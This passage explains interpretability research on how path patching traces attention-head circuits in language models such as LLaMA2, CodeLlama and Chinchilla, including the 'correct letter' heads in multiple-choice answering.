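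Studies of intermediate-sized models also most often measure direct effects on the output. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* reports these effects for LLaMA2-7B-chat and Qwen2.5-7B, where a few heads in the middle and upper layers dominate. Tang and colleagues followed longer chains in CodeLlama-13B but checked the result on Gemma-2-2B rather than Llama-3.1-70B, which would have taken too much compute to patch.

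Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, patched paths to receivers inside Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla. On multiple-choice questions, they identified "correct letter" heads, which attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right answer and copy it. They then changed only what each earlier component contributes to these heads' queries, to test which components determine where the heads attend.

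They measured the attention that the receiving heads gave to each letter, rather than the logits. This means the experimenter doesn't have to run the layers after the receiver for every pair. The measure tests the link itself without interference from later components, but it doesn't directly show how much a path contributes to the answer.

In ordinary patching, head 18 in layer 24 had a very large effect on the answer, although it wrote little to the output directly. Path patching explained this effect by showing that the head strongly influences where the correct letter heads attend. It reads from the text of the right answer and seems to send them information about which option that text belongs to. Lieberum and colleagues stopped there, so they did not establish how the head finds the right text.
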